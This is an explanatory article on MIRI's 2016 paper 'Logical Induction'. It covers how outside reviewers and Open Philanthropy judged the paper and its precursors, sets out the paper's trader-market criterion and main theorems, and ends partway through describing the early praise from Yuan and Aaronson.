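# How outside experts received MIRI's 2016 logical induction paper

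## MIRI, the problem of uncertain mathematics, and how reviewers judged its work before the paper

Logical induction is a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Scott Garrabrant, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Andrew Critch, Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor set it out in *Logical Induction* (2016), a long paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI is a small nonprofit that works on the mathematics of AI safety outside the universities. It considered the result more significant than the papers that had led up to it. Six days before the paper came out, MIRI announced a grant from a funder whose reviewers had read MIRI's earlier papers and were mostly unimpressed.

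### Uncertainty about facts that logic has already settled

*Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan, 2016) opens with the question of what the 10^100th decimal digit of pi is. The digit has a definite value but would take hopelessly long to calculate. A sensible person who had to bet would give each of the ten possible digits a probability of about one tenth.

This is called logical uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about a statement that logic already makes true or false but that nobody has worked out. A weather forecaster is uncertain about tomorrow because they lack facts about the atmosphere, whereas someone who wonders about the digit of pi lacks only computing time. MIRI's *New report* (2015) describes a logically uncertain reasoner as one that knows the programming language and the program but not what the program will output. Such uncertainty is common. For example, a programmer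 who wants the faster of two sorting methods for a particular dataset could run both, but that would defeat the purpose of saving time, so the programmer guesses from experience.

Standard probability theory has trouble with such guesses, because it usually asks for coherence. A reasoner's probabilities are coherent if every provable statement gets probability 1 and if, whenever two statements provably exclude each other, the probability that one or the other holds is the sum of their separate probabilities. The logician Haim Gaifman developed this notion in 1964. Its consequence for pi takes three lines:

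1. Suppose the digit is in fact 7. A long enough calculation proves it, so "the digit is 7" is a theorem of ordinary arithmetic.
2. Coherence gives every theorem probability 1.
3. A coherent reasoner is therefore certain of the 7, and gives the other nine digits probability 0, before calculating anything.

The same three lines work for any provable statement, so a coherent reasoner must know every logical consequence of what it believes. Philosophers call this idealisation logical omniscience.

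The betting argument for coherence has the same problem. A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money however the facts turn out, and a classic test of rational belief is that a reasoner should never accept one. A reasoner who gives the digit 7 a probability of one tenth will sell for ten cents a ticket that pays a dollar if the digit is 7. If the digit is 7, the sale loses ninety cents, and the loss is certain because arithmetic cannot turn out any other way. If the digit is not 7, buying the ticket at that price is a sure loss. The reasoner therefore fails the test merely for not having done a calculation it could not do. *Logical Induction* traces the complaint that coherence demands omniscience back at least to I. J. Good in 1950, and credits Ian Hacking with proposing weaker versions of the Dutch book test in 1967. The paper's own criterion also weakens the test, by limiting what the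 bettors on the other side can compute.

### What MIRI was, and why it cared about pi

MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. For years it mostly wrote about the dangers of advanced AI, tried to influence intellectuals and helped run a conference, the Singularity Summit. In 2013 it took its present name and turned to technical research. It spent $1.65 million in 2015 and had an annual budget of about $2 million, according to Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the grantmaker that reviewed it in 2016. MIRI worked apart from mainstream academia, often on problems that belonged to no established subfield, so few people clearly had the background to judge its work.

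Most of MIRI's research fell under a programme called agent foundations, which sought a mathematical theory of idealised reasoners and decision-makers. (In May 2016 MIRI added a second programme, closer to current machine learning, but had done little on it by the time of the review.) Nate Soares, then executive director, described the method in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* (2016). The researchers imagine trying to design a safe AI system in theory, with a computer the size of Jupiter if necessary, and look for steps that nobody knows how to carry out even then. One such step was reasoning about computations too long to run.

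Soares used logic because it already had good tools for expressing claims such as "this program outputs 7", not because he expected advanced AI systems to be theorem provers. He said MIRI would switch to better tools if they turned up. His argument depended mainly on the premise that people are unlikely to make an advanced system's abstract reasoning reliable without a principled theory of how it reasons. Anyone who rejects that premise can admire the mathematics and still see little use in it, and several of the 2016 reviewers took roughly this position.

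### Two partial solutions

In April 2016, Soares announced two papers in MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* (2016) and called them perhaps the institute's most significant results of the past year. Each addressed one thing we would want from a reasoner that is not omniscient. First, it should respect logical relations between claims before it can prove the claims themselves. For example, the probabilities it gives to "this program outputs an odd number" and "this program outputs an even number" should add up to no more than 1. Second, it should learn statistical patterns, so that after seeing many digits of pi, it gives a much later digit a one-in-ten chance of being a 7.

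*Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) addressed the logical relations between statements. No program can be fully coherent, so Abram Demski had earlier proposed one that keeps revising its probabilities and becomes coherent in the limit. Coherence in the limit is too weak a requirement, because a program could meet it while giving a theorem any absurd probability until it found a proof, then changing the probability to 1.

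Garrabrant and colleagues therefore put constraints on the intermediate stages. Take any quick method for writing down an endless list of statements, where "quick" means that the nth statement appears after a number of steps polynomial in n. An inductively coherent program has to satisfy three conditions:

- Its probability for a contradiction falls to 0.
- Along any quick list in which each statement provably implies the next, the program's probability at stage n for the nth statement settles to a limit.
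- For any three quick lists such that, at every position, exactly one of the three statements is provably the true one, the probabilities that the program gives at stage n to the three nth statements approach a total of 1.

A short proof shows how much follows from the last condition. Suppose a quick method lists only theorems, and the other two lists both repeat the same contradiction forever. Exactly one of the three statements is then true at each position, so their probabilities approach a total of 1. The probability of the contradiction approaches 0, so the program learns to give the theorems a probability that approaches 1, even if the length of their shortest proofs grows faster than exponentially.

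Garrabrant and colleagues modified Demski's program to show that such a program exists. Their version draws other programs at random, favoring short ones, and treats each one's output as a list of claims. It accepts a list if it finds no contradiction with what it has already accepted. A statement's probability is the chance that it ends up among the accepted claims. In their conclusion, they conceded that they had no reason to expect the method to assign a probability of one tenth to each possible value of a distant digit of pi.

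*Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor, 2016) supplied something like the missing half. It used the framework of online learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program draws on a pool of forecasters to predict a sequence item by item. The program normally sees each outcome before it makes the next prediction, but with long computations the outcomes arrive later and later. One of the paper's examples is a sequence whose nth item records whether the 10^n-th digit of pi is a 7.

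Growing delays make the usual measure, regret, unreliable. Regret is the gap between a program's total loss and that of the best forecaster in the pool. Their example uses fair coins. Everyone predicts the first coin once, the second ten times before seeing how it fell, the third a hundred times, and so on. The right forecast is always one half. The latest coin accounts for about nine tenths of all predictions made so far, so if a gambler always says "heads", his total loss drops below that of the forecaster who says one half whenever the latest coin comes up heads, and rises far above it whenever the coin comes up tails, and these swings never stop.

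Their algorithm, EvOp, compares two forecasters only on a subsequence of predictions, each made after the result of the previous one is known, so the gambler can no longer place a hundred bets on one toss. EvOp copies whichever forecaster does best in its worst comparison with a rival. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that if some forecaster in the pool gives the optimal probabilities on a part of the sequence, EvOp's predictions on that part converge to them. This is a strong assumption, and the convergence can be extremely slow. The proof also covers only sequences generated by chance. The authors expected it to carry over to fixed facts such as the digits of pi, but they lacked the definition of randomness needed to prove that. They also had no reason to expect EvOp to respect logic. It might give "this computation outputs 1" and the opposite claim probabilities that do not add up to 1.

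Each paper thus acknowledged lacking the other's strength. Combining the two methods would be natural, but MIRI reported that this looked quite difficult. A rough explanation is that the first method builds its probabilities from whole collections of claims that are consistent with one another, without scoring how often claims of a given sort have come true, while EvOp uses only such scores and ignores the claims' logical content. The April announcement left open whether one algorithm could have both properties. Garrabrant had been pursuing the statistical property for some time. In *History of the Development of Logical Induction*, he recalls a conversation at MIRI in August 2014 about giving a late digit of pi a probability of one tenth. He also recalls a first algorithm for a related test, from March 2015, that he considered hacky and ugly.

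### Open Philanthropy's review

Both April papers went to critical readers almost at once. Open Philanthropy was considering a grant to MIRI, found its research hard to assess, and asked for notable results from the previous 18 months. MIRI sent five. Open Philanthropy had asked for a selection weighted towards newer staff and wanted to avoid older papers on which its adviser Paul Christiano might have collaborated, so the five were not simply MIRI's best.

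Four technical advisers took part: Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Two of them read each of the four results that had been written up. Open Philanthropy also commissioned eight external reviewers, seven of them computer science professors and one a graduate student. Its breakdown by paper adds up to only seven, with two reviewers for each of three papers and one for the fourth, and it does not explain the difference. Daniel Dewey, Open Philanthropy's programme officer for AI risk, separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda, and a day-long meeting followed.

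Before any reviews came in, Soares wrote down how he thought the external reviewers would react to each paper. His probabilities appear here beside the outcome.

| Result | Soares's forecast: good / meh / bad | External reviews |
|---|---|---|
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* | 10% / 65% / 25% | One, favourable |
| *Optimal Predictors* (unfinished draft) | 25% / 35% / 40% | Two, unpublished; reviews of the draft "very mixed" overall |
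| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% / 60% / 20% | Two, both unenthusiastic |
| *Asymptotic Convergence* | 8% / 57% / 35% | Two, both critical |
| Logical induction (not yet written up) | No forecast | None |

In Open Philanthropy's summary, internal and external reviewers found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". Its advisers compared the whole output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years, and they thought a supervised student would get substantially more done. The advisers also generally doubted that solving the agent foundations problems would be crucial for reducing risks from AI. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

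The paper on HOL was the exception to the "unimpressive" verdict. HOL is a formal logic that computer scientists use to check proofs by machine, and Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar had built a way to use it to reason about proofs in a copy of itself, to any chosen number of levels. The external reviewer, whose report is in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), guessed that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. One of the internal advisers called it the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but in the same review rated it "less promising than usual" as safety research, because real AI systems would probably reason by heuristics rather than by proving theorems. Praise for a proof therefore does not necessarily mean support for the research programme behind it.

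*Asymptotic Convergence* received the harshest verdict. One external reviewer thought that any competent graduate student with some mathematical maturity could derive its main results in a day or two, because the algorithm was simple and only had to finish eventually, not efficiently. The other external reviewer estimated that an expert would need a couple of weeks, plus a month or two to write the argument up correctly. Soares agreed that the algorithm was easy to come up with and added little to what people knew, and said that neither April paper was especially compelling alone. He was interested in the fact that the obvious ways of getting the two properties did not fit together. His reply is fair, but it concedes the point Open Philanthropy had asked about, which was how good each paper was.

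The other external reviewer found gaps in the proof of the main theorem. The proof treated a random quantity as fixed and asserted without argument that a sequence of random variables forms a Markov chain. Soares accepted that it was "a bit lax", and Jessica Taylor posted clarifications. The same reviewer also asked why the paper had ignored the field's standard method, which averages the forecasters and gives more weight to those with lower past losses. Soares had a good answer to this, since the paper's coin example was included to show that this method fails. After each long run of heads, the method would favor the gambler.

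The coin example did not convince the reviewer who spoke of "a day or two", who believed that the honest forecaster's regret does vanish in expectation and that the usual measure could therefore stay. The two sides seem to be using different definitions. The paper picks the best forecaster after the coins have fallen and then averages over the possible outcomes, which leaves a large regret. If one averages before picking, no gambler beats the honest forecaster. Soares did not respond to this point, but he wrote that he agreed with nearly all of the review.

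An external reviewer of *Inductive Coherence* who was keen on the general area wrote that MIRI's researchers were "smart guys" with "no real computer science sensibilities". The reviewer asked why the paper's three conditions were the right ones, and objected that the algorithm takes doubly exponential time and that a user who stops it early cannot tell how far its current answer is from the final one. Soares replied that he was after an ideal standard of reasoning, in a field where the existing ideals could not be computed at all, so for him "doubly exponential" mainly meant "computable". He also defended the unusual choice of problems, arguing that MIRI could contribute most where established methods fit badly. An internal reviewer raised running time as a safety concern, because a guarantee about what a system will eventually believe does not cover a system that thinks for a fixed period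 and then acts. This reviewer would rather have seen work on the known overconfidence of working algorithms. Soares thought such work worthwhile but expected other researchers to do it anyway. He guessed that the underlying disagreement was about whether AI could be made safe without a principled theory of its reasoning.

MIRI had told Open Philanthropy in advance that reviewers would probably be unimpressed without far more discussion than they had time for, whether or not it had made real progress. If that is right, the lukewarm verdict is weak evidence about its progress either way. But an institute that had made no real progress could make the same prediction and be equally correct. Soares's detailed forecasts are more informative. He expected "meh" to be the most common reaction to three of the four papers, and for the two April papers that was about right or a little generous. He was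 wrong about the HOL paper, which he gave a one-in-ten chance of a good review, and he had written that he would be quite surprised by serious technical flaws. He also thought that someone of the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson's calibre would probably get at least a little excited on seeing the two April papers side by side.

Open Philanthropy gave $500,000 for one year, with a strong chance of renewal. It had considered about $1.5 million a year for two years, enough for four to six more full-time researchers, but decided against it because of its reservations about the research. It made the smaller grant largely for other reasons. MIRI had been early in explaining why it is hard to give AI systems the right goals, it brought new people into the field, and its senior staff had spent a lot of time on the review. Open Philanthropy also somewhat distrusted its own assessment, and noted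 that Christiano, who had thought about these questions longest, tended to be the most optimistic of its advisers about MIRI's work.

### The fifth result

The last of the five submissions was logical induction. When Open Philanthropy was commissioning external reviews, MIRI's researchers could only explain the result in person, and MIRI asked for confidentiality. No external reviewer saw it. MIRI presented it to Dewey and Christiano, who each wrote a review for Open Philanthropy. The public compilation contains nine reviews, all of the three finished papers. Dewey's and Christiano's reviews are not included and do not seem to have been published since. The verdict of "unimpressive" is therefore based almost entirely on other work. Open Philanthropy recorded that MIRI considered the new result more impressive than its older ones, and said it would remain substantially uncertain about this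 until it could study a written version.

When MIRI (2016) announced the grant on 6 September, it called the reviews "generally negative" and most of the criticisms reasonable. But it was more confident than the reviewers that the two April papers had been steps in the right direction because, it said, they had led directly to a more significant result. Nobody outside MIRI could read that result yet, so outsiders could not check the claim.

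The paper followed on 12 September. In MIRI's announcement post, *New paper*, Soares wrote that the method came out of Garrabrant's attempts to get both April properties at once. He warned that a paper this large undoubtedly still contained bugs, and asked readers to report them.

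## What the paper proves, step by step

*Logical Induction* judges a reasoner by how well it does as a bookmaker. Every day the reasoner posts a probability for every mathematical sentence, and a large class of computer programs may bet against it at those odds. The reasoner passes if no program in the class can win without limit while risking only a limited amount. The authors collected 17 properties that earlier writers had wanted in a reasoner that is not logically omniscient. They designed their algorithm to have two of these, computability and resistance to exploitation, and then proved that ten others follow.

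### A market in sentences

The reasoner gets its information from a deductive process, a program that publishes a finite list of sentences each day and never withdraws one. In the paper's standard example, the list for day n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for whole numbers) provable in at most n characters. A more concrete example is a community of mathematicians who submit machine-checked proofs to a public database.

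The reasoner's probabilities act as prices. A share in a sentence is worth a dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents means a probability of 75 percent. "Logical Induction" describes a huge spreadsheet with a row for each sentence and a column for each day, which the reasoner fills in one column at a time. The daily columns separate what the reasoner believes now from what it could work out with more time. For example, most people know straight away that 1+1+1+1 is even, but they have to count if the row of ones is long.

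The bettors are called traders. On day n, a trader writes down a strategy that sets how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell, as a function of all prices through that day. The reasoner must accept the order at its posted prices. For example, a trader that buys three shares of one sentence at 40 cents and sells two shares of another at 30 cents pays a net 60 cents. Only efficiently computable traders count, meaning those that can write their strategy for day n in time polynomial in n.

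A strategy must also be continuous, so that a tiny change in a price causes only a small change in the order. To ensure this, traders can build strategies only from prices and rational numbers, using addition, multiplication, maxima and a form of division whose divisor is never less than 1. One such strategy compares the price of a sentence with the price of its double negation, then buys the cheaper one and sells the more expensive one in proportion to the gap. Oscar Cunningham, in a comment under Yuan's post, gave an example of what the rule excludes: a trader cannot bet for a sentence whenever its probability is above 60 percent and against it otherwise. It has to move gradually from one bet to the other in some small interval around 60 percent.

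### What it means to beat the market

Most of a trader's shares will be in sentences that nobody has settled yet, so the paper values those shares separately in every world that is still plausible. A world labels every sentence true or false. It is plausible on day n if it makes every sentence published so far true and respects the words "and", "or" and "not". It may still contain deeper contradictions. Early on, for example, a plausible world can make both "this digit of pi is 7" and "this digit of pi is even" true, because the process has not yet published anything that connects the two. A program can check this shallow consistency for any finite set of sentences, but no program can check full logical consistency in general.

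A trader exploits the market if its plausible net worth, taken over all days and all worlds plausible on those days, is bounded below but not above. Suppose the price of "1+1=2" is stuck at $0.50, a trader buys one share a day, and the deductive process outputs the theorem on day 20. By day 19 the trader has spent $9.50 and its shares are still worthless in some plausible world, so its lowest plausible net worth is -$9.50. From day 20 each share is worth $1 in every plausible world, so the trader is $10 ahead that day and gains another 50 cents every day forever.

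Shares can also make money without ever paying out. Suppose arithmetic proves "A or B" but can never prove A or B separately. A trader buys ten shares of A at $0.20 and ten of B at $0.30, for $5 in total. Once the process publishes "A or B", at least one is true in every plausible world, so the holding is worth at least $10. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains that a market that paid only when a proof appeared would be a market in provability, where shares in a sentence that can be neither proved nor refuted would be worth nothing, as would shares in its negation. Valuing shares by what they are worth in plausible worlds lets such a sentence keep a probability above 0, and the probabilities of the sentence and its negation still add up to 1.

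The definition at the centre of the paper (Definition 3.0.1) now fits in a sentence. A market satisfies the logical induction criterion, relative to a deductive process, if no efficiently computable trader exploits it relative to that process. Any market that satisfies the criterion is a logical inductor. In slides on *Logical Induction* from August 2016, Andrew Critch wrote the same condition as an implication that must hold for every such trader T:

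> If MinPWorth(T) > −∞, then MaxPWorth(T) < +∞.

The two quantities are the lowest and highest plausible net worth that T ever reaches. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a short version of the paper, described the excluded trader as having "finite risk tolerance" and unbounded profits. The criterion limits the trader's computing time. It also allows the reasoner to lose money, as long as its losses to any one trader with bounded risk stay finite.

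### Pricing a digit of pi

A logical inductor must learn frequencies, even though the criterion doesn't mention them. Take a list whose nth sentence is "digit number Ack(n,n) of pi is a 7". Ack is the Ackermann function, which soon outgrows any tower of exponentials, so no known method could compute the digit by day n. The list needs such a function because the nth digit of pi can be computed in polynomial time, so a trader could know it on day n. Suppose that about one in ten of the digits on the list is a 7, and that the price of the nth sentence on day n stays at 0.30.

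A trader sells one share for 30 cents, waits until the process settles the sentence, and then sells a share in whichever sentence is current. Nine times in ten the digit is not a 7 and the trader keeps the 30 cents. One time in ten it has to pay out a dollar and loses 70 cents. Its average gain per share is

0.9 × 0.30 − 0.1 × 0.70 = 0.20.

After 1,000 settled sales it has taken in $300, paid out about $100 and gained about $200, and its profit keeps growing. Its losses are bounded because it has only one unsettled share at a time. An early run of 7s can put it in debt, but the debt stops growing once the proportion of 7s settles near one in ten. It has to wait for each share to settle before selling another, because a trader that sold one every day, while the digits took longer and longer to compute, would pile up unsettled shares. In some plausible world, all of them would be 7s, so its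 possible debt would have no limit.

So the price of 0.30 cannot last. A price of 0.12 cannot last either, because a seller still gains 2 cents a share, nor can a price of 0.05, because a buyer gains 5 cents a share. If the price kept straying from 0.10 by more than some fixed amount, however small, a trader could profit again and again. The nth sentence's price on day n must therefore approach 0.10. Much later, when the process settles that digit, the sentence's price goes to 0 or 1.

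Theorem 4.4.2 makes this precise for a list that is quick to write down, contains only provable or refutable sentences, and is pseudorandom with some frequency p. Pseudorandom here means that the proportion of true sentences converges to p in every infinite part of the list that an efficient rule can pick out. The rule may use the market's own prices and may give some sentences more weight than others. For such a list, the price of the nth sentence on day n converges to p.

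Nobody has proved that the digits of pi behave like this. Mathematicians do not even know whether each of the ten digits turns up a tenth of the time in the long run, which Yuan called a wide open problem. The result about pi is therefore conditional. The probability a logical inductor gives to a 7 ends up at 10 percent if no efficient rule can pick out places where 7s are more or less common than usual. If such a rule exists, a trader may use it, and the inductor's probabilities have to reflect it.

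The simple definition of pseudorandomness leaves out lists whose overall frequency never converges, like the growing batches of coin tosses in the April 2016 paper on delayed feedback. "Logical Induction" builds a similar list from pi. The first sentence is about whether a digit far into pi is even, the next ten are all about a second digit, the next hundred about a third, and so on. Theorem 4.4.5 covers such lists by requiring frequencies to converge only on selections sparse enough that one item can be settled before the next comes up. If the digits are hard to predict in this sense, the nth sentence's price on day n converges to 0.5.

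A related group of theorems concerns calibration. Suppose a list of decidable sentences can be generated quickly, and a logical inductor keeps giving sentences on it a probability of about 80 percent. If the proportion of those sentences that are true converges, it converges to about 80 percent. "Logical Induction" notes that calibration alone is a weak property, because a reasoner could improve its calibration by saying "80 percent" about things it knows to be true. The paper also proves that no efficient way of selecting sentences will reveal a lasting bias in the inductor's probabilities, again provided that the frequency of truth among the selected sentences converges.

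### How to compute the prices

This matters only if some market can meet the criterion. "Logical Induction" proves that for any deductive process, some computable sequence of prices is a logical inductor (Theorem 3.6.1), and the proof describes a program that computes those prices.

The algorithm begins by listing every efficient trader. No general method can tell whether a given program runs in polynomial time, so "Logical Induction" pairs every possible program with every polynomial. On day n, each program runs for the number of steps its polynomial allows, and if it has not produced a valid strategy by then, it makes no trades that day. The resulting list includes every efficient trader and no inefficient ones.

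Some of these traders would lose unlimited amounts, so the next step gives each one a budget. Suppose a trader with a $5 budget is already down $3 in some plausible world. If today's order could lose another $4 in that world, the program halves the whole order so that the trader can lose at most the $2 it has left. If the trader is already down $5 in some plausible world, the program stops it from trading. An exploiting trader has bounded losses by definition, so some whole-dollar budget is large enough never to restrict it. Nobody knows in advance which budget that is, so the program includes a copy of each trader for every budget of $1, $2, $3 and so on.

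The program then adds all the copies into one combined trader, which the paper calls the trading firm. The copy of trader k with a budget of b dollars gets the weight 2^(−k−b), so the copy of trader 1 with a $1 budget gets a weight of 1/4. Trader k joins on day k, which keeps each day's calculation finite. The firm can never be more than $2 down, because the sum of b × 2^(−k−b) over all k and b is 2. If the copy of trader 3 with a $5 budget makes a million dollars, the firm receives 1/256 of that, about $3,900, less whatever the other copies lose. A fixed fraction of an unlimited profit is still unlimited, so if any efficient trader can exploit the market, the firm can too.

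The remaining step is to set prices that the firm cannot exploit. This looks circular, because the prices depend on the firm's orders and the orders depend on the prices. In a simple case with one trader and one sentence, the trader buys 10(0.5 − p) shares at price p, or sells if that number is negative.

| Price p | Order | Gain if the sentence is true | Gain if it is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | Buys 2 | +$1.40 | −$0.60 |
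| 0.40 | Buys 1 | +$0.60 | −$0.40 |
| 0.50 | None | 0 | 0 |
| 0.60 | Sells 1 | −$0.40 | +$0.60 |
| 0.70 | Sells 2 | −$0.60 | +$1.40 |

At 0.50 the trader makes no trade, so it gains nothing in either case. To find such prices in general, the authors use a rule that adds to each price the number of shares the trader would buy at it. The rule then replaces any result below 0 with 0 and any result above 1 with 1. Here, before any such replacement, the rule takes p to p + 10(0.5 − p), which is 5 − 9p. The only price it leaves unchanged is 0.5, the solution of p = 5 − 9p.

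With many sentences, the possible price lists form a cube with one dimension for each sentence the firm trades that day. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, any continuous rule that maps such a cube to itself leaves at least one point unchanged. At that point, for each sentence, the firm either does not trade, buys at a dollar, or sells for nothing, so it cannot profit. In his slides on *Logical Induction*, Critch describes the result as prices at which the traders "mostly trade with each other" and take little of the reasoner's money.

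Brouwer's theorem shows that the point exists but not how to find it, and repeating the adjustment does not work. In the example, a price of 0.4 goes to 1 and then alternates between 0 and 1 forever. The program instead tries lists of rational prices one by one until it finds a list at which the firm can gain at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n, whatever the truth turns out to be. In the example, any price within about 0.0002 of 0.5 is good enough on day 10. The firm's total gains are at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, which is one dollar, so neither the firm nor any efficient trader can exploit these prices.

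The argument works only if a trader's trades vary continuously with the price. Suppose a trader buys one share if the price is below 0.5 and sells one share otherwise. When it buys, it gains more than 50 cents if the sentence is true, and when it sells, it gains at least 50 cents if the sentence is false. The adjustment rule then moves every price below 0.5 to 1 and every other price to 0, so it has no fixed point.

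If the paper allowed discontinuous traders, no logical inductor could exist. Standard techniques from logic make it possible to write, for each day, a sentence that is true exactly when its own price that day is below 0.5. A trader that buys the sentence when its price is below 0.5 and sells it otherwise wins at least 50 cents each time, because the sentence is true whenever the trader buys and false whenever it sells. By waiting for each bet to settle before making the next, the trader exploits every possible market. A continuous trader cannot do this, because at some price between those at which it buys and those at which it sells, it must do neither. "Logical Induction" describes the restriction as giving traders only finite-precision access to the prices.

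### What follows from the criterion

"Logical Induction" proves most of its theorems in the same way. It supposes that the prices lack some desirable property and describes a trader who would make unlimited profits from its absence. Since no such trader exists, the prices must have the property.

The price of each sentence must settle to a limit. If it kept falling below 0.40 and rising above 0.60, a trader could buy a share at the low price and sell it at the high one, making at least 20 cents each time. The limits are also coherent. If a theorem's price settled at 0.95, a trader could wait for the process to publish the theorem and then buy a share every day at a profit of 5 cents. Similar traders enforce the other conditions of coherence. Demski's earlier program was already coherent in the limit, so the more interesting theorems are about what happens before then.

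Theorem 4.2.1 is the main one of these. It shows that logical inductors have a property that inductively coherent programs already had. On any list of theorems that can be generated quickly, the price of the nth theorem on day n converges to 1, however long the proofs are. Suppose, for example, that a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no proof covers all inputs at once. One can prove the claim for any single input by running the program, which may take a very long time, but writing down "on input n the program outputs 0, 1 or 2" is quick. If the inductor kept pricing such claims at 0.90, a trader could buy one, wait for the run to finish, collect the 10 cents of profit and start again. After finitely many days, the inductor therefore gives each new claim a high probability, long before the deductive process reaches it. "Logical Induction" compares the inductor to G. H. Hardy, who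 had to check Ramanujan's results slowly but could learn to trust new ones before he had a proof.

A "day" in these theorems is not a fixed amount of computing time, and the inductor's days are extremely long, but for some lists even day n is too short to work out the nth answer. Critch's slides on *Logical Induction* describe such a list, in which f is any computable function and the nth sentence is equivalent to "this sentence has no proof of at most f(n) characters". Every such sentence is true if arithmetic is consistent, and its shortest proof has more than f(n) characters. If f is chosen to grow faster than the inductor's running time, the inductor still ends up believing each sentence by its day, even though it could not have written out the proof by then.

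Logical inductors also satisfy the condition from *Inductive Coherence* on claims of which exactly one is true. The day-n prices of such claims approach a total of 1, and this holds for any number of quick lists, not only three. *Logical Induction* extends the result to any linear relation between truth values that can be written down quickly. For example, if exactly three of seven claims are true each time, the seven prices come to total about 3 and keep that total while new evidence moves the individual prices. Respect for logical relations and learning of frequencies, which the April 2016 papers had achieved separately, both follow from the one criterion.

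If a sentence can be neither proved nor refuted, its limiting price lies strictly between 0 and 1. If the price fell towards 0, a trader with one dollar could buy a share at 50 cents, another at 25 cents, another at 12.5 cents, and so on without running out of money. The sentence always remains true in some plausible world, and in that world the trader's worth would grow without limit. Arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so the inductor's probability that arithmetic is consistent converges to a value below 1. But for any computable function f, however fast it grows, the inductor's probability on day n that no proof of at most f(n) symbols leads to a contradiction approaches 1.

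Theorem 4.11.1 concerns the inductor's beliefs about its own prices. Since a program computes the prices, "today's price of this sentence is between 0.6 and 0.7" is itself a mathematical sentence and has a price. The theorem covers any quick list of sentences and, for each one, the claim that its price on day n lies in a given interval. The inductor's probability for the claim approaches 1 when the price is inside the interval by some small margin, and 0 when it is outside by such a margin. The margins can shrink to zero as the days pass. The theorem gives no guarantee when the price is almost exactly at an endpoint, which is how the inductor avoids paradox.

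The self-referential sentences from the argument about continuity show why. Each is true exactly when its own price on day n is below 0.8, and the inductor's price for them converges to 0.8. "Logical Induction" explains this with a story about a friend with a precise brain scanner, who asks how likely you think it is that at 10 tomorrow morning you will give this very claim a probability below 80 percent. Growing confident in the claim makes it false, and doubting it makes it true. The stable response is to stay so close to 80 percent that you cannot tell whether the scanner will find you below it. Similarly, no efficient trader in the market can tell whether the price will be below 0.8.

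The last major group of theorems is about trust in later beliefs. In the limit, the inductor's probability for a sentence today matches the probability it expects to give the sentence on a chosen later day. If it expected the price to rise from 0.40 to 0.60, a trader could profit by buying now. Theorem 4.12.4 extends this to conditional probabilities. Roughly speaking, if the inductor currently gives a sentence a low probability, its probability for that sentence conditional on later giving it more than 95 percent is still at least 95 percent. The theorem uses a blurred version of "more than 95 percent", because the sharp version fails for self-referential sentences. For example, if a sentence is true exactly when its later price is below 0.5, then learning that the later price will be 0.5 or more proves the sentence false.

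MIRI presented the self-trust result as support for the intuition that people can reasonably rely on their future thinking, even though Gödel's theorems prevent a formal system from proving that it is fully reliable. The result does support this intuition, but the trust holds only in the limit, so on any particular day the inductor's confidence in its later beliefs may be misplaced.

### The limits that the paper states

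"Logical Induction" calls its algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical" and says that it fails the paper's efficiency requirement. The algorithm is slow because each day it searches through lists of rational prices by brute force and tests each candidate against every way of labelling the relevant sentences true or false, and the number of labellings can double with each extra sentence. The traders must be efficient, but the inductor that has to withstand them is far slower. The paper notes that a narrower class of traders, such as those that run in time proportional to n², would give an inductor that runs faster but misses more patterns.

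A separate weakness is that the criterion sets no limit on how long learning takes. When "Logical Induction" says that an inductor learns something "in a timely manner", it means that for any margin of error, the price of the nth sentence on day n eventually stays within that margin. The paper warns that this may take a very long time. A related theorem shows that a logical inductor is still a logical inductor if every price on its 23rd day is changed to 0, because traders can gain only a finite amount from one bad day. The same is true of any finite number of bad days, so the criterion by itself guarantees nothing about the prices on a given date.

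Gaifman proposed that a reasoner who sees more and more instances of a true general claim should become certain of the claim. No computable method can do this and also be coherent in the limit. "Logical Induction" gives up Gaifman's requirement, so its inductor can be confident that arithmetic produces no contradiction in proofs up to any given length and still doubt that arithmetic is consistent. The paper leaves two further requirements open, which are giving sensible answers to questions such as what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false, and letting long-known evidence count in favour of a newly invented theory.

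The algorithm also cannot direct its computation toward particular statements. Under the paper's Desideratum 15, a reasoner should be able to concentrate on the claims that matter for a decision and use only as much computation on them as the decision needs. The authors accept that their method does not do this, because it only learns from what the deductive process publishes, and they discuss the problem among their open questions in section 7.4. Mike Shulman, commenting under Yuan's post, understood that discussion to mean that nobody can direct the inductor to look for evidence about a chosen statement. Someone who cares about one conjecture has to run the whole market and wait for the conjecture's price to become informative.

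## Why mathematicians and computer scientists praised it

The paper's early admirers judged it as theory, so its slow algorithm did not bother them. Most of the signed praise is in two blog posts. Qiaochu Yuan explained the paper on the n-Category Café, a group blog on mathematics, physics and philosophy, a week after it came out. Scott Aaronson, a complexity theorist with a large readership, recommended it in October 2016. Neither wrote as a referee or claimed to have checked the proofs.

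### Aaronson's recommendation

Aaronson (2016) gave the paper one paragraph of a news round-up, *Stuff That's Happened*. He wrote that it took "direct aim" at his readers' recurring question of how anyone can sensibly give a probability to a claim about a digit of pi too distant to compute. He described the answer as a market in "mathematical truth futures", where no polynomial-time trader should be able to make infinite money from patterns the prices don't reflect.

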